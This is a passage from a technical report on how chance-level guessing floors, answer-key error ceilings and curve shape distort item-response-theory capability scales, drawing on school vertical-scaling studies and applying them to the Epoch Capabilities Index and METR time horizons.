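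Dhar and colleagues found that when questions were translated, estimates of c agreed better across languages than estimates of discrimination, though less well than estimates of difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on MGSM was 0.41 for c, 0.18 for discrimination and 0.52 for difficulty. They see this as evidence that chance-level success is a stable property of a question. That is hard to accept for MGSM, whose problems have no options to guess among. There, c more likely reflects some other lasting property, such as a problem being so simple that nearly every model tested could solve it.

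*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reanalysed the data from Zhou and colleagues and calculated how much information 29,309 of the questions provide at several ability levels. Most provided very little at the ends of the scale. The information was below 0.0001 for 70% of questions at the weakest model's ability and for 88% at the strongest model's. For comparison, a four-option question provides about 0.0001 when its difficulty is five units above the model's ability. Averaging over the uncertainty in each question's difficulty lowered these shares to 9% and 7%, because some of the plausible difficulties are closer to the model's ability. This averaging makes the calculation more stable, but it doesn't add any new answers to the data.

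Mandujano Reyes also found that only 2 of the 66 possible pairs of models differed in ability with more than 95% probability. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because the standard error of a raw score on 29,309 questions is at most 0.3 percentage points and the models ranged from Gemma-2B to DeepSeek-V3. But the analysis also leaves out one source of uncertainty, the location of the floor, because it holds c at its estimated value.

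### Choosing a value for c

Setting c in advance often makes sense because fitted values are so unreliable. The natural choice is 1/k, as in Kearns's curve. This value is easiest to defend when the program always records one of the options as the answer and the options appear in random order, so that always picking the same letter is no better than guessing. For free-response questions whose answers nobody could guess, the equivalent choice is c = 0.

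A fixed c of 1/k is too high when tempting wrong options mislead weak models or when unreadable answers count as wrong. With c = 0.25, Yi-34B-Chat, which scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, would have no finite ability estimate. LOGIST, an early program for fitting the three-parameter model, made some allowance for tempting options. According to de Ayala, it estimated c only for questions where the sample could plausibly include test-takers near the floor. It gave the other questions a common value, by default 1/k − 0.05, or 0.20 with four options. This default is sensible for pupils but risky for a language model scoring at chance, because in the earlier example c = 0.20 gives pure guessing a finite ability of −2.7. Evaluators can refit with c at 0.25 and at 0.20, and treat any model whose estimated ability changes a lot as unmeasured.

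Estimating one c for a whole group of questions requires far fewer weak models than estimating one for each question. A single model that guesses on all of MMLU's questions would give an estimate of a shared c with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A shared c works if the questions have the same format and number of options; otherwise, evaluators can use one value per type. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) does this for a vocabulary test that mixes real words with invented ones. A test-taker who says "yes" to everything is right about every real word and wrong about every invented one, so a single floor would fit neither type. The study tried a range of values and kept the two that best predicted held-out answers.

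A prior on c lets the estimates differ between questions but keeps them within a plausible range, and de Ayala recommends trying it first when c is hard to estimate. For example, a prior can carry the same weight as 20 answers from floor-level test-takers, five of them right. With four floor-level models, the estimate for a question could then range only from 21% to 38%, whereas their raw success rate could range from 0% to 100%. A prior is a good choice when the data include some weak models but too few for each question. If the data include none, the estimate is just the value the researchers chose for the prior, and a fixed c would be more transparent.

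Estimating c freely for every question is defensible only with many models near the floor, probably hundreds, from different families and with the options shuffled. Few AI data sets meet that standard. When one does, the estimates are most useful for finding odd questions, such as those that weak models answer correctly far more often than chance. Researchers can then check those questions for a memorised answer, a clue in the wording or a mistake in the options.

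## How do floors and ceilings compress or stretch a scale across generations?

A capability scale turns scores into distances, which depend on where the scale puts each test's floor and ceiling. Suppose two models score 27% and 40% on a four-option test whose questions are all equally difficult, with a discrimination of 1. A scale that ignores guessing places the models at the logits of their raw scores, −0.99 and −0.41, which are 0.59 apart. A scale that corrects for chance first changes the scores to 2.7% and 20%. Their logits are −3.60 and −1.39, so the same two models are now 2.21 apart.

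### Distances near the floor

The reason is easiest to see in odds. Let o be a test-taker's odds of knowing the answer and c the guessing parameter. In the three-parameter model, the odds of answering correctly are

(o + c)/(1 − c).

When o is large, adding c makes little difference, and the raw logit follows ability closely. When o is much smaller than c, the odds stay close to c/(1 − c) even as ability changes. A small rise in ability raises the raw logit by o/(o + c) times that amount. This fraction is one half for the model that scored 40%, where o is 0.25, and about a tenth for the model that scored 27%, where o is 0.027.

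Ignoring the floor places weak models closer together on the scale. Correcting for it spreads them out, but the weaker model's position then depends heavily on the exact value used for the floor.

| Assumed floor | Place of the 27% model | Place of the 40% model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.99 | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| 20% | −2.34 | −1.10 | 1.25 |
| 24% | −3.19 | −1.32 | 1.87 |
| 25% | −3.60 | −1.39 | 2.21 |
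| 26% | −4.29 | −1.46 | 2.84 |

When the floor is set near 25%, a one-point error in it shifts the weaker model by 0.4 to 0.7 units and the stronger one by less than 0.1. Errors of that size are easy to make. A model that always answered D on MMLU would score 26.9%, almost as much as the weaker model here.

Luck adds more uncertainty. On a test as short as GPQA Diamond, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger model's place runs from −2.10 to −0.89. The weaker model's interval has an upper end of −2.10 and no lower end, because it reaches the chance level. On a test as long as MMLU, the weaker model's interval runs from −4.06 to −3.27, still about six times as wide as the stronger model's. If the floor is 25%, 2.21 is a better estimate of the distance between the models than 0.59, but on a short test the scores can't show how far below the stronger model the weaker one is.

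### Wrong keys as a ceiling

The same thing happens in reverse at the top of the scale. Scores of 90% and 94% are 0.55 apart in raw logits. But if 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that knows every answer will score only 95%, so 94% is just one point below the maximum. Measured against that 95% ceiling, the two scores are 1.65 logits apart.

The four-parameter curve represents the ceiling with an upper limit d, the counterpart of the guessing parameter c. If a share e of the answer key is wrong, d = 1 − e. Errors in the key don't move the floor, because a pure guesser matches the key on one question in k whether the key is right or wrong.

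| Assumed ceiling | Distance between 90% and 94% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 |
| 97% | 0.89 |
| 96% | 1.14 |
| 95% | 1.65 |
| 94.5% | 2.24 |

A limit of 95% applies to the test as a whole, not to each question. A model's chance of being marked correct on a sound question rises towards 1 with ability. If the answer key is wrong, that chance falls from about 1/k, where k is the number of answer options, towards 0, because stronger models give the true answer more often. Evaluators can therefore look for faulty keys among the questions that strong models fail more often than weak ones do.

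We know only roughly how many errors real answer keys contain. In part of MMLU's key, Wang and colleagues found wrong answers amounting to 2.2% of all the benchmark's questions. The full error rate is at least that high, but 2.2% is far too low to explain why scores levelled off at 86% to 87% in 2024. Either the rest of the key was much worse or something else held the scores down.

High scores on GPQA Diamond limit the plausible number of errors in its answer key. A system that scores 95.5% agrees with the key on all but about nine of the 198 questions. The key can have more errors than that only if the system gave some of the same wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised them. Even a small share of errors would greatly widen the gaps between top systems in logits. The first and third systems in Vals AI's results are less than two questions apart, which is a gap of 0.17 logits if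 the ceiling is 100% and 0.96 if it is 96%.

FrontierMath is the extreme case, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of its problems in June 2026. Some corrections may not have changed the answer, so the old ceiling is unknown, but scores from before and after that date have different ceilings.

### Removing guessed answers from a school scale

The floor distorts the distance between two models on a single test. On a vertical scale, guessing can also distort the estimated difficulty of the questions, and therefore the positions on the scale of test-takers who never guessed. The best evidence for this comes from schools. In *Controlling Guessing Bias in the Dichotomous Rasch Model*, Andrich, Marais and Humphry (2016) studied the answers of 37,528 Australian pupils in Years 3 to 9 to a national reading test.

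The Rasch model is the two-parameter model with the same discrimination for every question. Many school programmes build their scales with it, although it makes no allowance for guessing. Andrich and his co-authors kept the model and removed the answers most likely to be guesses. Their method compares four analyses:

1. Fit the Rasch model to all the answers, which gives a first estimate of every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty.
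2. Use these estimates to predict each pupil's chance of success on each question. Delete every answer with a predicted chance under 0.30, whether it was right or wrong, and fit the model again.
3. Return to the full set of answers and fit the model once more, but hold the average difficulty of some easy questions at its value from the second analysis. Pupils rarely need to guess on easy questions, so the second and third analyses now share a zero, and any remaining differences in difficulty show the effect of guessing.
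4. Hold every difficulty at its value from the second analysis and estimate all the pupils' abilities again from their complete answers.

A predicted chance of 0.30 means the question lies about 0.85 logits above the pupil. Deletion should depend on the predicted chance rather than on whether the answer was right. Deleting only right answers would leave weak pupils with only wrong answers on hard questions, which would make those questions look too difficult.

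Andrich and colleagues found that removing the bias caused by guessing mainly changed the unit of the scale, by different amounts at different points along it. Stronger pupils moved up relative to weaker ones. Older pupils are stronger on average, so an uncorrected scale understates how much pupils learn between Year 3 and Year 9.

The strong pupils gain most, even though the weak ones do most of the guessing, because lucky answers make hard questions look easier. The table shows the difficulty you would estimate with the Rasch model, using pupils of known ability, for a four-option question with a true difficulty of 2.

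| Pupils' ability | Share who know the answer | Share who answer correctly | Apparent difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 34% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 1.49 |
| 4 | 88% | 91% | 1.68 |

If many weak pupils take the question, it appears much easier than it is, and strong pupils get too little credit for answering it. Deleting the weak pupils' answers raises the question's estimated difficulty, along with the estimated ability of pupils who can answer such questions. The estimated difficulty of an easy question, with a true difficulty of −2, would shift by only about 0.3 even with pupils of ability 0.

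Allowing for guessing moved the weaker model down in the example of the two AI models, but here it moves the strong pupils up. Both changes widen the gap between weak and strong. Which end appears to move depends on where the scale's zero is set, and Andrich and colleagues tied theirs to easy questions.

Simulations support this account. *Anchors aweigh* (Waterbury and DeMars, 2021) simulated answers with known growth between grades and known amounts of guessing, then scaled them with the Rasch model. The growth estimates were unbiased when either the growth or the guessing was zero. As both increased, the model underestimated growth, though less so when easy questions linked the grades. For example, if every pupil in one grade has ability 0, every pupil in the next has ability 1, and both grades answer a four-option question of difficulty 1, the raw logit of their success rises by only 0.70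 rather than 1.

Guessing can distort a scale even for questions that nobody can guess. *Controlling Bias in Both Constructed Response and Multiple-Choice Items* (2018) analysed numeracy tests that mixed multiple-choice questions with questions requiring a written answer. Removing the effect of guessing from the multiple-choice questions also changed the difficulty estimates of the written ones, probably because all the questions share one set of ability estimates. Lucky guesses raise the ability estimates of weak pupils, so the written questions those pupils fail look harder than they are. A scale that combines MMLU with FrontierMath could have the same problem.

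Guessing can also make fair questions look biased. DeMars and Jurich (2015), in *The interaction of ability differences and guessing when modeling DIF*, simulated two groups far apart in ability. When they fitted the Rasch model, hard questions appeared to favour one group and easy questions the other, although none of the questions was biased. Someone comparing 2020 models with 2026 models could similarly conclude that the older models are unusually good at certain hard questions, when they have only guessed.

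Removing answers also discards some information. In the simulations in *The Effects of Probability Threshold Choice on an Adjustment for Guessing*, higher thresholds generally reduced bias but increased standard errors. The reduction in bias was the larger effect under most conditions.

How well the method works also depends on who guesses. If pupils guess only when a question is far above them, the remaining answers contain almost no guesses. If everyone who doesn't know an answer guesses, as the three-parameter model assumes, then 62.5% of pupils whose ability equals a question's difficulty answer it correctly, and their answers stay in the data. In that case, removal reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

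Removing likely guesses has a more serious limit for AI models. Weak pupils in Year 3 also answer questions suited to Year 3, so they keep most of their answers. A language model that scored 27% on a hard test and took no easier one would lose nearly all of its answers. Removal can improve the estimates for hard questions and strong models, but it can't place a weak model on the scale if that model has only ever scored at the floor.

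### Eight scales from one set of answers

How to model guessing is only one of several choices that stretch or compress a scale. In *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*, Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008) built eight vertical scales from the same answers to Colorado's state reading tests, which combined multiple-choice and written questions. About 56,000 pupils took the tests in each grade each year.

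The eight scales came from three choices with two options each. The researchers used either the Rasch model or the three-parameter model, with matching versions for the written questions. They either fitted each test separately and then linked them, or used a hybrid method that fitted two years of the same grade together. They estimated each pupil's ability either by maximum likelihood or with a Bayesian method. They considered all eight combinations defensible. The table gives the average growth per year from grade 3 to grade 5, in logits, for 40,690 pupils who mostly stayed at the same school.

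| Model | Ability estimate | Separate fitting | Hybrid fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | Bayesian | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Rasch | Maximum likelihood | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Three-parameter | Bayesian | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Three-parameter | Maximum likelihood | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The fastest growth is about 1.7 times the slowest, even though the pupils and their answers are the same. Part of the difference is a harmless change of unit, but the scales also show different patterns over time. The next table shows the Bayesian estimates for the pupils who were in grade 3 in 2003.

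| Scale | Grade 3 to 4 | Grade 4 to 5 | Grade 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch, separate | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Rasch, hybrid | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Three-parameter, separate | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Three-parameter, hybrid | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Growth keeps slowing on the first and third scales, but on the second it stops slowing after grade 5. Changing a scale's unit can't make these patterns match, because it would multiply all three gains on that scale by the same number.

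The choice of scale also affected which pupils seemed to be improving fastest. Across the eight scales, correlations between estimates of individual pupils' growth ranged from 0.53 to almost 1. Estimates of how much each school had added to its pupils' results agreed better, with correlations of at least 0.79. Even so, 271 schools were rated above average in grade 4 on one scale and only 207 on another.

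A ranking by growth can change with the scale, because growth is a difference between two points on it. Suppose one AI developer's models improve from 27% to 40% on a four-option test, while another's improve from 60% to 75%. The second developer's models improved more in raw logits (0.69 versus 0.59), but the first's improved more in logits computed after correcting for chance (2.21 versus 0.83). The correction changes which developer ranks first by growth, but it doesn't change the order of the four scores.

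### The dispute over scale shrinkage

Researchers in educational testing have argued for decades about whether the differences between pupils grow or shrink with age. According to ACT, an American testing organisation, older types of scale usually showed the spread of scores growing with age, which fitted the common belief that above-average pupils learn faster. When researchers built item response theory scales from the same or comparable data, the spread stayed constant or fell. A fall in spread from lower to higher grades is called *scale shrinkage*.

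One side of the dispute takes this as a sign that the newer scales are faulty. These scales may compress the upper grades, for instance because questions become more complex as well as harder. Ignoring guessing could have the same effect, because it makes hard questions look easier than they are.

The other side can reply that the older scales produced the growing spread. Many of them expressed a score as a grade equivalent, the school grade in which the average pupil gets that score. If pupils learn less each year as they grow older, the same difference in ability corresponds to more grades at older ages. For example, if the spread stays at 1 logit while yearly growth falls from 0.8 to 0.4 logits, the spread in grade equivalents doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 grades.

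In the Colorado data, whether the spread of ability shrank or grew across grades depended on the scaling model. With separate fitting and Bayesian estimates, the standard deviation of ability fell by 21% between grade 3 and grade 7 on the Rasch scale, from 0.74 to 0.59. On the three-parameter scale it rose by 8%, from 0.93 to 1.00. Both scales were based on the same answers, so the shrinkage on the Rasch scale can't simply reflect a change in the pupils.

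With maximum likelihood estimation, the spread fell on both scales, by 32% and 6%. Part of that drop is probably due to better measurement, because the grade 3 test was shorter than the later ones. A shorter test makes the estimates noisier, so the youngest pupils look more different from one another than they are.

*The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (Briggs and Weeks, 2009), a later analysis of Colorado pupils, again compared eight scales and found little evidence of shrinkage. Growth slowed on all eight, but its apparent speed depended on how much the scaling choices had "stretched" or "compressed" the scale.

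Shrinkage also seems to be uncommon in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared the scales of 16 American states for grades 3 to 8. The spread tended to fall in nine states for reading and five for mathematics, and most of the decreases were very small. The states used different tests as well as different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one choice as the Colorado study did, but it does suggest that item response theory doesn't inevitably cause shrinkage.

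### A false slowdown from the wrong curve

Slowing growth is much more common than shrinkage. In the 16 states, the average gain in reading fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8. In mathematics it fell from 0.53 to 0.33. Gains trended downward in 15 states for reading and 14 for mathematics. Dadey and Briggs also found that whether a state used the Rasch or the three-parameter model explained very little of the variation between states.

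Pupils may really learn less each year as they get older. A simulation by Briggs shows that the linking procedure doesn't have to create this pattern. He set the true gains between four grades at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 logits, with the same spread in every grade, and the Rasch model recovered gains of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. But his simulated pupils answered exactly as the Rasch model assumes, and real pupils may not.

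Bolt, Deng and Lee (2014), in *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling*, examined what happens when the curve has slightly the wrong shape. They generated answers from the *logistic positive exponent model*, which raises the usual curve to a power ξ:

P = [σ(a(θ − b))]^ξ.

The exponent ξ can be thought of as the number of steps in a question, all of which must succeed. With ξ = 2, a test-taker who has a 50% chance on each step has a 25% chance on the question. The usual curve is symmetric, so it leaves the floor in the same way as it approaches the ceiling. With ξ above 1, the curve is asymmetric, because one unit of ability moves the logit of success by ξ units far below the question's level but by only one unit far above it.

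The next table shows the consequence for a two-step question with a = 1 and b = 0. The test-taker gains one unit of ability each year. The last column gives the gain in the logit of success, which someone fitting a symmetric curve would interpret as growth.

| True ability | Chance of success | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 1.4% to 7.2% | 1.69 |
| −1 to 0 | 7.2% to 25% | 1.45 |
| 0 to 1 | 25% to 53% | 1.24 |
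| 1 to 2 | 53% to 78% | 1.10 |
| 2 to 3 | 78% to 91% | 1.04 |

Growth seems to slow by more than a third, although the true rate never changed. Rescaling the unit would not correct this, because it would not change the ratio of the first gain to the last.

In the simulations by Bolt and colleagues, two- and three-parameter scales produced a similar false slowdown, consistent with the slowdown common on real vertical scales. The error in the curve's shape looked negligible, so the usual fit checks might not detect it. They also found that asymmetric curves generally fitted real answers better than the usual ones. A false slowdown is therefore a serious possibility in school tests, but these results don't show how much of the observed slowdown is false.

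Bolt and Liao (2022), in *Item Complexity*, argue that complex questions, as in mathematics, produce the asymmetry that creates a false slowdown. They expect the opposite asymmetry on verbal tests, where questions involve little problem-solving and more able pupils also guess better. By the same reasoning as in the table, this should make growth seem to speed up. Ignoring a floor has the same effect, because a model's first real progress hardly changes its raw score. A scale can therefore contain several errors at once, and they may partly cancel out.

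When hard questions measure something different from easy ones, a single scale may follow a curved path through several abilities, as Liao, Bolt and Kim point out in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*. A pupil moving up such a scale may first improve mainly at one skill and later mainly at another, so equal distances don't stand for equal amounts of the same thing.

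### What carries over to trends in AI

A floor, a ceiling or an asymmetric curve has the same effects whether the test-taker is a child or a language model. The invented series below shows how these can change a trend. One model a year takes the same four-option test, and the models' places on the scale are in logits.

| Year | Score | Place, no floor or ceiling | Gain | Place, floor 25% and ceiling 95% | Gain |
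|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | −0.99 | | −3.53 | |
| 2 | 40% | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.30 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 94% | 2.75 | 0.55 | 4.23 | 1.67 |

The last year brought the least progress in raw logits but the second most with a floor and a ceiling. Setting the ceiling at 96% instead of 95% would reduce the second figure for that year from 1.67 to 1.16. Someone reading the table could report that progress nearly halved in the final year or that it held steady, and couldn't tell from the scores alone which is right. Any growth rate on a capability scale, including those that Epoch AI publishes for its index, is uncertain in the same way to the extent that it relies on scores near the ends of a test.

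Asymmetry is plausibly a problem for AI scales too. Many recent benchmarks use long tasks, such as changing a large program, in which one failed step can spoil the result. Their curves may resemble those of multi-step school questions. If so, fitting a symmetric curve would exaggerate early progress compared with later progress.

The size of the school effects doesn't apply to AI. Andrich and colleagues had data on tens of thousands of pupils, most of them taking questions near their own level. AI data sets contain at most a few thousand models, and many older models were tested only on questions far above their level. The slowdown in school growth also doesn't predict one in AI, because it describes children growing older, whereas a new language model is a different test-taker, usually built with more computation and better methods.

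Changing the scale affects the distances between models more than their order. Like chance correction, any rising curve keeps two models in the same order on a single test if the scale uses only their total scores, though models at or beyond the floor or ceiling may tie or have no defined position. If both models took the same set of benchmarks and one did at least as well on each, a rising curve can change how far ahead that model is overall but can't put it behind.

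The order is less secure when each model leads on some benchmarks. Suppose model F scores 27% on a hard four-option test and 70% on an easier free-response test, while model G scores 40% and 62%. In raw logits, G leads by 0.59 on the first test and F leads by 0.36 on the second, so G leads by 0.12 on a simple average. Chance correction raises G's lead on the first test to 2.21 and its average lead to 0.93. If the hard test counted for only a quarter of the total, the correction would turn a 0.12 lead for F into a 0.28 lead for G.

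## How do today's capability indices treat scores near the floor?

A capability scale built from many benchmarks needs a rule for scores at chance or zero. The best-known such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), corrects these scores for guessing and leaves out models with too few informative scores. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so the index now treats weak models differently than the 2025 paper it is based on did.

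### From a raw score to the index

The index applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks. A model of capability C has an expected score of σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. This curve runs from 0 to 1 and has no guessing parameter, so on benchmarks where guessing earns points, Epoch AI rescales the scores "so that random guessing performance is scaled to zero". If a benchmark has a known error rate, Epoch AI also rescales scores so that the highest attainable one is 1. The old version of FrontierMath's first three tiers had errors in 43% of its problems, so a raw score of 30% becomes 30/57, or about 53%.

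When scores are rescaled so that chance equals zero, those below chance turn negative, such as the 15% that Epoch AI recorded for Yi-34B-Chat's badly formatted answers on GPQA Diamond. All scores are then clipped to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. A model with badly formatted answers, one that guessed and scored exactly 25%, and one that solved nothing on a free-response test would therefore all score 0.1%.

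Clipping is necessary because Epoch AI describes the noise in scores with a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves for quantities strictly between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the observed score follows

Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν), where ν = (1 − 4σ_b²)/(4σ_b²).

Here σ_b, the benchmark's noise, is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. At an expected score of μ, the standard deviation is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), which shrinks towards zero as μ approaches 0 or 1.

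### What a clipped zero does to the estimate

Suppose a benchmark has a noise of 0.1, the central value in Epoch AI's prior. Then ν is 24. For a score clipped to 0.001, the likelihood is highest when

ψ(24μ) − ψ(24(1 − μ)) = ln(0.001/0.999),

where ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The solution is an expected score of about 1.2%, well above the clipped score itself. It moves if the clipping value changes.

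| Score after clipping | Best-fitting expected score | Its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6% | −3.6 |
| 0.001 | 1.2% | −4.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7% | −4.9 |

Clipping to 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would lower the best-fitting capability by about 6 index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and by about 2 on the steeper ARC-AGI. The likelihood is also so broad that, by the usual 95% criterion, a clipped zero is compatible with expected scores from 0.07% to 4.6%. On ARC-AGI this range covers about 20 index points, as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

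Clipping also turns a score of zero into evidence against extreme weakness, even though a true zero fits an extremely weak model at least as well as a moderately weak one. If the expected score were 0.001%, the beta distribution would put nearly all its probability below the clipped score of 0.001 (0.1%), and that exact score would be about 450 times less likely than at the peak. The fitting program can fit this score by raising the model's capability, lowering the benchmark's difficulty or flattening its slope, since it estimates all three together.

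A second problem with multiple-choice tests is that the assumed noise almost disappears as the expected score approaches zero. That is reasonable for free-response tests, where a very weak model fails nearly every time, but guessing keeps multiple-choice scores noisy at the floor. For example, if a model gets 61 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right in one run, its corrected score is 7.7%. About 4% of pure guessers would do at least as well. If each answer is an independent draw, this result is about 5 times as likely from a model with an expected corrected score of 9.4% as from one with 0.1%. Under the beta distribution with a noise of 0.1, it is about 150 times as likely. A lucky guesser's score can therefore count as strong evidence of ability in the index, although averaging several runs and including other benchmarks make this less likely.

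### Which weak models the index leaves out

Epoch AI limits these problems by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. The lower limit corresponds to a raw score of 32.5% on a four-option test, 55% on a two-option test and 10% on a free-response test. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including those at the floor.

Whether a weak model qualifies for the index depends largely on which tests people have given it. Suppose a small model scores 27% on MMLU, 26% on GPQA Diamond and 2% on a set of mathematics problems, but does moderately well on three easy tests. Only three of its six scores count towards the minimum, so a fourth easy test could get the same model into the index. Such gaps in testing are common because Epoch AI's staff tend to evaluate frontier models first, as they explain in a discussion under *Introducing the Epoch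 Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The index also excludes every model released before 2023 because there is too little data on them, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 are missing regardless of their scores. For its separate indices for mathematics and other fields, Epoch AI requires a model to have at least two scores between 5% and 95% in the field.

The rule for the main index is sensible, because four informative scores usually outweigh any number of scores at the floor. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 58% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and at 3% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a noise of 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 0.4 logits for the AIME score and 1.2 for the FrontierMath score. With equal slopes, the AIME score would then carry roughly eight times as much weight. But the weak models that remain under this rule are a selected group, so their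 average is a poor guide to weak models in general.

### The paper behind the index

The original paper, published in December 2025, fitted the same curve by least squares. Ho and colleagues kept models with at least four scores, wherever in the range those scores fell. They describe their input as average accuracies and note that scores on a four-option test normally start at 25%, yet their curve starts at 0%. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI describes the random baseline as "often (but not always) 0%".

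Using raw accuracies in this curve can give misleading results. On WinoGrande, whose difficulty of 0 and slope of 1 fix the scale, each question has two options, so a model that guesses scores about 50%. That score corresponds to a capability of 0 on the curve, even if the model knows nothing. Chance-level scores can thus make weak models look too capable, or hard multiple-choice benchmarks look too easy.

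Scores near zero on free-response tests have the opposite effect, raising the estimated difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. They warn that these estimates are especially uncertain. With a slope of 1, for example, a model of capability 2 has an expected score of 1.8% on a benchmark of difficulty 6 and 0.2% on one of difficulty 8. These predictions differ by less than two percentage points, so least squares barely distinguishes the two difficulties.

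They also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two fitted almost equally well. The mean squared error was 0.0095 for the line and 0.0098 for the S-curve, while AIC was slightly better for the S-curve. But near the floor they give very different distances in capability. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, expected scores of 0.1% and 1% are 2.3 units apart. On a line with the same steepness in the middle, they are less than 0.04 units apart, and every capability at or below the lower cut-off gives exactly 0%. We can't tell from the data which distance is closer to the truth, because most of the evidence comes from the middle of the curve.

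### Why growth looks slower with the early models

Using data from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). When they added about 100 scores from earlier years, the estimate fell to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46). Floor effects, sparse data and a real acceleration could each contribute to the difference.

Floors would push the estimate in the right direction, because a curve that ignores guessing places the early models too high. On MMLU, the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and most of the strongest models of early and mid-2024 scored about 86%. Correcting for chance increases the first part of that climb, from 43.9% to 60%, by nearly half, from 0.65 to 0.95 logits. It increases the rest, from 60% to 86%, by only 14%. On this test, the correction would therefore increase early progress by more than a quarter relative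 to later progress. The effect could be larger on two-option tests.

The early capability estimates could be too high or too low, because the dataset has only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023. In the longer analysis, a version of GPT-3 has a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is considerably larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The jumps would be equal if GPT-3's capability were 0.63. That would lower its predicted score on WinoGrande from 73% to 65%, and a poor prompt or a few unsuitable benchmarks could produce an error of that size. Ho and colleagues suggest that the estimates for older models may partly explain why GPT-5's jump looks so large.

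A real acceleration could explain the difference on its own. When the researchers allowed the growth rate to change once in the data from 2023 onwards, it rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. If the slower rate had applied from the start of 2019 until that month, and the faster one from then until November 2025, average growth would have been about 0.43 units a year, close to the 0.42 they found.

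The method for detecting accelerations is not very reliable, though. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. The measured change, 1.95-fold, also fell just short of the researchers' twofold threshold. Later evidence also suggests an acceleration. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, the best models' index scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The reasoning models in this series scored well above the bottom of the index, so floor effects in their own scores are unlikely to explain the faster rise.

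*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* offers another explanation, that the acceleration in 2024 may be a measurement artefact. It argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so two measures built from them can share the same distortion, and that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step on the index. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That is true within the fitted curve, where equal steps change the logit of success on any one benchmark by the same amount, but it doesn't show which curve is right near the floor.

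The acceleration seems most likely to be mainly real, though floor effects may exaggerate it. The paper gives fairly good evidence that its measure of capability rose faster after early 2024 than before, but only weak evidence about how fast models improved before 2023. Refitting the same scores with and without chance correction would show how much of the measured acceleration depends on the floor.

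### Time horizons and the chance term

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. The model's success rate falls along an S-curve as tasks get longer.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended this method from software to other fields, including scientific questions and mathematics competitions. It added to the curve a chance term, c, that has the same role as the guessing parameter in the three-parameter model. The term is 1/n for questions with n options, 0 for free responses and 1/1000 for the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

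For some benchmarks, METR had only a model's overall score, so it assumed a typical slope, where the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. The table applies this slope to an invented test of four-option questions that each take a skilled person an hour.

| Score | Horizon without a chance term | Horizon with c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 minutes | 12 minutes |
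| 30% | 23 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 27% | 19 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 25% | 17 minutes | no finite estimate |

Pure guessing would give a horizon of 17 minutes without the chance term. Including the term makes the estimate very sensitive to luck, because a three-point drop in score can cut the horizon from 2.8 minutes to 56 seconds. METR warns that this method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the typical task length. On the AIME, the term makes almost no difference unless a score is very close to zero. A score of exactly zero has no finite horizon with or without the term.

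METR's trend lines use only models that set a new record, so a weak model released later doesn't affect them. However, some of the earliest record-holders scored close to chance. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond. On a test like the one in the table, leaving out the chance term would make the horizon for that score more than three times as long. Including the term lowers the start of such a trend and makes later growth look faster.

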